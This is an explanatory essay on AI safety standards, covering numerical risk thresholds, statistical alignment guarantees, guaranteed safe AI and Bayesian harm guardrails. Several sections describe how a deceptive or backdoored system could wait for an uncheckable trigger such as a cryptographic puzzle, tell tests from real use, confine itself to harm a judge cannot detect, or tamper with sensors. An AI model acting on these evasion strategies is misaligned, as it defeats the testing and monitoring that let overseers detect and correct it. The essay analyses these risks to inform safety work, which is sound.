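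A safety case states how its evidence supports its conclusions, so reviewers can challenge the reasoning. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument behind the current version of the DO-178 standard and found its reasons for linking evidence to conclusions hard to discern. But an explicit argument can still be bad. Rushby cites an independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, which found the aircraft's safety case worthless. He sees an advantage in standards because they draw on a whole industry's experience, while a developer may write a safety case alone.

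### Should AI have numerical limits?

Supporters of numerical limits want rules that regulators can enforce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, a phrase that names the right danger but is too vague to enforce consistently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for thresholds based on measurable probabilities, which outsiders could test.

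*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing limits for misuse on expected harm. Analysts would describe representative scenarios, estimate the harm without AI and the harm that AI adds, and link a model's test scores to those estimates. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 cyberattacks a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 3 percent, it adds $10 million, which a regulator could compare with a limit.

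The objection is that nobody has enough evidence to justify the inputs. If the number of attacks, the rise in the success rate and the damage per attack could each be three times the estimate, the added harm could be $270 million. A developer who wants to release a model has a reason to choose the lower values. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* itself concludes that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin for a numerical limit. The FAA's old position on software is a precedent for this objection. The agency set a strict numerical target for airplanes but declined to apply it to software because nobody could estimate the failure rate.

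Numerical limits seem workable for failures in ordinary use, such as wrong medical advice, because developers can count them and regulators can repeat the count. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a limit would mostly test the developer's assumptions, so capability thresholds and design rules seem a better basis for decisions. Developers should still publish their estimates and inputs, so outsiders can compare the inputs with later incidents.

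## Could a high-probability guarantee serve as a standard for alignment?

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. A statistical standard for alignment would require that, with confidence 1 − δ, the system acts against those intentions in at most a fraction ε of cases from a stated distribution. This is much easier to check than a guarantee about every possible input. Whether it is strict enough depends mostly on how much damage one failure can do.

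### Why a low failure rate may not be enough

Suppose a single failure could cause irreversible harm, for example by releasing a pathogen. Retraining the system afterward would come too late, so what matters is the chance of any failure during the whole time people use it. For N independent cases, this chance is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

At 40 million cases a day, a failure probability of one in a billion means about 15 failures a year. To show with 95 percent confidence that a year of use has less than a 1 percent chance of any failure, testers would need to run about 300 years' worth of cases without a failure. The ratio is the same for any volume of use, because with N cases a year the failure probability per case has to be below about 0.01/N, and the rule of three then requires about 300N trials without a failure.

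Some failures are blunders, in which a system handles an unfamiliar situation badly. A system that stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended is more dangerous, because its failures consistently work against people. One can reasonably tolerate some blunders and still want a worst-case guarantee against deliberate harm.

Failures can also cluster when many copies of one model run at once. Suppose 10,000 copies each fail on 0.1 percent of days. If the failures are independent, about 10 copies fail on a typical day, and the rest can help contain the damage. If a single event triggers them all, every copy fails together on about one day in 1,000. The failure rate per copy is the same in both cases. Shared triggers also make testing slower, because 10,000 copies that pass on the same day may amount to only one trial, and collecting 2,995 clean days takes more than eight years.

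The guarantee is also weak if the harm judge misses harmful outputs. If the judge catches only one harmful output in 100, a limit of 0.1 percent on flagged outputs becomes a limit of 10 percent on harmful ones. If it catches none, there is no limit on harmful outputs. For example, a capable model might write software with a security hole that no reviewer could find.

### A system that waits

Let B be a system that always behaves well, and let W be a copy that behaves the same way until its input contains a particular event, such as the result of an election that is still years away. No past input contains that result, so B and W give identical outputs on every past input, and testing on more of them cannot distinguish the two systems. The certificate for W is true, because W never fails on the distribution the certificate refers to, but W may fail every time after the election.

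Testers could write fake election reports, but some triggers are impossible to fake. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a cryptographic puzzle that the system expects someone to solve. W might wait until it sees the two prime factors of a 600-digit number that nobody has factored, and it could check the factors by multiplying them together. A person could also plant the trigger, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that some planted triggers are cryptographically hard to detect.

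The center notes that a system could even misbehave at random, without a trigger. If it did so once in 10 million cases, it would probably pass a million tests, yet it would fail about four times a day in a service handling 40 million cases daily. The statistical bound would usually be valid, but far too loose to rule out this harm.

### When average performance is enough

These objections are much weaker in a low-stakes setting, where a small number of decisions makes little difference. Only the system's average behavior over a long period matters, and developers can retrain it before serious damage builds up. They don't have to predict how inputs will change, because the system keeps learning from the inputs it receives.

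The mathematical argument concerns regret, which is the system's total loss minus that of an aligned model facing the same cases. After each decision, training moves the system's settings a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let η be the step size, G the largest gradient, and D the initial distance between the system's settings and the aligned model's. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), each step reduces the squared distance by at least 2η times the extra loss on that decision, minus η²G². The squared distance starts at D² and can't fall below zero, so after T decisions

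regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

The best step size, D/(G√T), makes the right-hand side D·G·√T. Average regret per decision therefore shrinks like 1/√T, for any sequence of inputs.

In practice, feedback arrives late. If training lags k decisions behind, and one decision can change the outcome by at most ρ, a reasonable goal is total regret on the order of ρk√T over T decisions. If ρ is $10 and k is 1,000, then, ignoring constants, the bound is 10 cents per decision after 10 billion decisions. After a million decisions, it is $10 per decision, which is the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing.

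The argument has demanding conditions:

- The loss must be convex. A neural network's loss is not, so for such systems the argument rests on the experience that gradient training usually works.
- The training signal must score decisions correctly, although some consequences take years to appear.
- The system must be unable to corrupt its training or seize resources between updates.

Even a low-stakes world can go badly wrong if people don't understand what the system is doing. Thousands of small, individually harmless changes could gradually remove important decisions from human control.

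When the conditions do hold, a limit ε on the failure probability also limits the expected damage. If each failure causes a loss of at most ρ, the expected damage from N decisions is at most εNρ. For 40 million answers a day, an ε of 0.1 percent and a maximum loss of $10 per answer, that is at most $400,000 a day, which a company or regulator can compare with the benefits.

Outsiders can also check a failure rate by drawing a new sample, and a regulator can tighten the limit from 1 percent to 0.1 percent as systems improve. Dalrymple and colleagues, who consider testing alone inadequate for dangerous systems, see a similar advantage in numerical assessments, because society can then set a maximum yearly frequency for harmful events of each size. Nobody can currently prove a comparable claim about every input to a large language model.

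### When a small probability means no failures

The high-probability and worst-case standards coincide if the failure probability is small enough. Suppose every allowed input x has a probability of at least q under the reference distribution. If the system fails on x with probability p(x), that input alone contributes at least q·p(x) to the overall failure probability p. Therefore

p(x) ≤ p/q for every allowed x.

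If neither the system nor the judge makes random choices, p(x) is either 0 or 1. In that case, if p is below q, the system never fails on an allowed input. If the system does make random choices, p has to be much smaller than q. For example, p must be below q/100 to keep the chance of failure below 1 percent on every input.

This is practical for a simple form with three questions and ten possible answers to each. The form has 1,000 possible inputs, so if all are equally likely, q is 0.1 percent. If 2,995 random trials produce no failures, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the program never fails. Testing each of the 1,000 inputs once would be quicker and give certainty.

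For uniformly random prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs and q is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Random testing would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ trials.

Analyzing the network instead of sampling from it would avoid those trials, but it isn't always feasible. The Alignment Research Center considers a system that fails exactly when its input solves a certain logic puzzle. If the puzzle has 300 yes-or-no variables, each possible input has a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰. Deciding whether p is below that number means deciding whether the puzzle has any solution, which is NP-hard in general.

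### Would a deceptive system slip?

The center argues that an estimate can be useful without being that precise. A deceptive system, which behaves well only until it sees a real opportunity to cause harm, has to judge whether each situation is a test, and it will occasionally be wrong. In OpenAI's replay study, for example, GPT-5.2 mistook up to about 1 percent of the runs from some traditional tests for real use.

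Suppose a deceptive system mistakes a test for a real opportunity once in a trillion cases and then acts on it. A billion tests would have a 99.9 percent chance of finding nothing. A benign system might do the same harm only once in 10³⁰ cases, because a catastrophic plan has many parts and the system is very unlikely to carry out all of them by accident. Estimates of tail risk could be wrong by a factor of a million for both systems and still distinguish them.

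The argument can work even if the judge misses most catastrophic plans. If it detected only one in 1,000, the deceptive system's estimated rate would fall from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁵, still far above the benign system's. But the argument fails for any kind of harm that the judge can never detect, if the deceptive system can predict this and restricts itself to that kind. It also fails if false alarms are too common. A judge that flagged one harmless plan in a billion would give both systems a rate of about 10⁻⁹, and the deceptive system's slips would add only 0.1 percent to that.

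The center's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI as the judge and give it advantages, such as extra time and the chance to question the stronger system and run experiments. The center acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to build a good enough judge.

The distribution of inputs matters too. A system that relies on circumstantial clues, such as the style of a question, can mistake a test for real use, but one that waits for the factors of a 600-digit number can't, because it can check them. If each factor has 300 digits, random text would contain both with a probability of roughly 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, far below the rate at which a benign system might cause the harm by accident.

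The center answers that testers must understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. If the system has reason to expect that someone will solve the puzzle, the estimate should include that knowledge. This seems right in principle, but extracting such knowledge from a network is an unsolved problem. The argument from slips is therefore more convincing for a system that has to guess than for one that waits for proof.

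### Putting the probability on the world instead of the inputs

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which checks what an AI system's actions would do in a mathematical model of the world. It has three components:

- The world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs, including how uncertain those predictions are.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
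- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

They rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with randomized tests at level 3 and a proved bound on the probability of failure at level 9. They compare the approach to civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

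The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most r at each of n steps, a plan that provably works in the model will work in reality with probability at least (1 − r)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps and an r of 0.1 percent, this lower bound is only 37 percent. Raising the bound to 99.9 percent requires an r of about one in a million. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 million correct predictions in a row, in the kinds of situations that the AI system will create. The problem of choosing a distribution therefore remains, but it now applies to testing the world model instead of the AI system.

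Critics doubt that adequate models are possible. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what some biological proposals would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Supporters reply that an inexact model can be useful if it errs on the side of caution. For example, one might screen new viruses by checking only for proteins that could help them enter a human cell, and reject any virus that has one. This would also block some useful gene therapies.

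People are harder to model than proteins. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest assuming a set of possible behaviors for each person and verifying the system against all of them. If the set includes every way a person might react to an argument, almost no conversation will pass verification, but a smaller set may omit an important reaction. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* finds it absurd to expect models to be both cautious and informative, and another asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology.

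Some critics think the approach requires a failure rate of zero, but Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can include probabilities of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The point about explicit assumptions is stronger, because people may not be able to read or check a model that exists inside a capable AI system.

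Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA stopped a planned phase of machine-learning research because general AI models were gaining the necessary skills faster than expected. A formally verified firewall became the leading candidate for a demonstration. In the program's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers timely international agreement on such safeguards less likely than before and makes cybersecurity the initial focus. Ammann also expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check. Software is a sensible place to start because its specifications are easier to write than those for the effects of a conversation.

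### Acting on a cautious theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive a bound on the probability that each action an agent considers will cause harm. They assume that one of a set of theories of the world is true, without knowing which. The highest harm probability that any of these theories predicts therefore can't underestimate the true one. Using this maximum would rule out nearly every action if the set included wild theories, so they ignore theories that the data have made sufficiently implausible.

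They begin with a prior probability for each theory and update it as data arrive. They rank the theories by their updated, or posterior, probabilities. A theory stays in the cautious set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Share of combined posterior so far | Predicted chance of harm |
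|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 9.1% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 50% |

The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.77 percent. With α at 5 percent, the set contains A and B, and the estimate is 2 percent. With α at 0.4 percent, it also contains C, and the estimate is 50 percent.

The theorem requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If the true theory has a prior of 10 percent and δ is 5 percent, α must be below 0.5 percent, so the agent has to use 50 percent and should probably not act. The proof uses the same betting argument as anytime-valid tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, so it stays above α and the true theory stays in the set.

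With that confidence, the bound holds at every moment and in every context, including those an attacker chooses. It doesn't require a reference distribution over inputs or i.i.d. data. In an unfamiliar situation, the remaining theories may disagree widely, in which case the guardrail blocks the action.

The weak point of this harm bound is the prior. The bound can be false if the true theory has a prior of zero, whereas a poorly chosen prior only loosens a PAC-Bayes bound. If the true theory's prior is positive but tiny, α must also be tiny, and the guardrail may block almost everything. Nobody knows the prior of the true theory, so nobody can be sure that α is small enough.

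Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent that chooses among ten options. The rewards depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there are 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a set limit counts as an explosion and ends the run. For 95 percent confidence, the theorem requires an α below about 1 in 20,000. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. Even when the guardrail used the true theory, allowing actions with up to a 10 percent chance of an explosion led to many explosions, because the total risk over 25 such actions can reach 93 percent.

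The method also addresses sensor tampering. A theory that predicts when harm happens and one that predicts when sensors record harm fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the sensors. For a small enough α, the cautious set is likely to contain both theories until then. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt. How to compute the cautious set for a realistic model of the world and how to stop an agent from finding errors in a learned estimate of the risk are still open problems.

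### The chance of training a dangerous system

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) apply the probability to the outcome of training. Their proposed AI system estimates how likely statements are to be true, and nothing in its training rewards it for the effects of its answers. The training data record an unverified claim as "this source said X" instead of "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. A guardrail releases or blocks each answer based on the system's estimates of harm.

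Their theorem states that

probability that training produces a dangerous system ≤ C × R.

The definition of R groups randomly initialized systems by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were 10⁻³⁰ and C a million, the probability that training produces a dangerous system would be at most 10⁻²⁴.

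The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the strength of the guarantee depends on C and R, which nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the system to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is modest because training never rewards that pattern. Both arguments are plausible, but training is a powerful search, and a dangerous pattern could happen to accompany something that training favors. The bound also describes the training procedure, much as δ describes a testing procedure, so it isn't the probability that one particular trained system is dangerous.

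The theorem doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or dangers that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't cover agents built from the predictor, although Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics can produce an agent with guarantees.

### What each side could accept

People who doubt the statistical standard could accept it for systems that can do only limited damage. Suppose an agent makes payments of at most $50, and separate software that it can't change stops it after $10,000 in a day. Even if the agent waited years for a trigger before stealing, it could take at most $10,000 before someone noticed. The limit has to apply to all copies together, since 10,000 copies with separate limits could take $100 million in a day.

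If harm could be irreversible, the doubters would need a judge with some chance of recognizing each kind of catastrophe, and a distribution that includes any situation that might trigger harmful behavior. A bound that holds in every context, like the one for cautious theories, could replace that distribution if there were good reason to trust the bound's prior. The bound would also have to cover the whole period of use instead of one case at a time.

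Supporters of a high-probability standard could accept a worst-case requirement against deliberate catastrophic harm if someone found a way to check it on large models. Until then, they can reasonably ask for statistical limits on failures that testers can count, and for restrictions on what the system can do.
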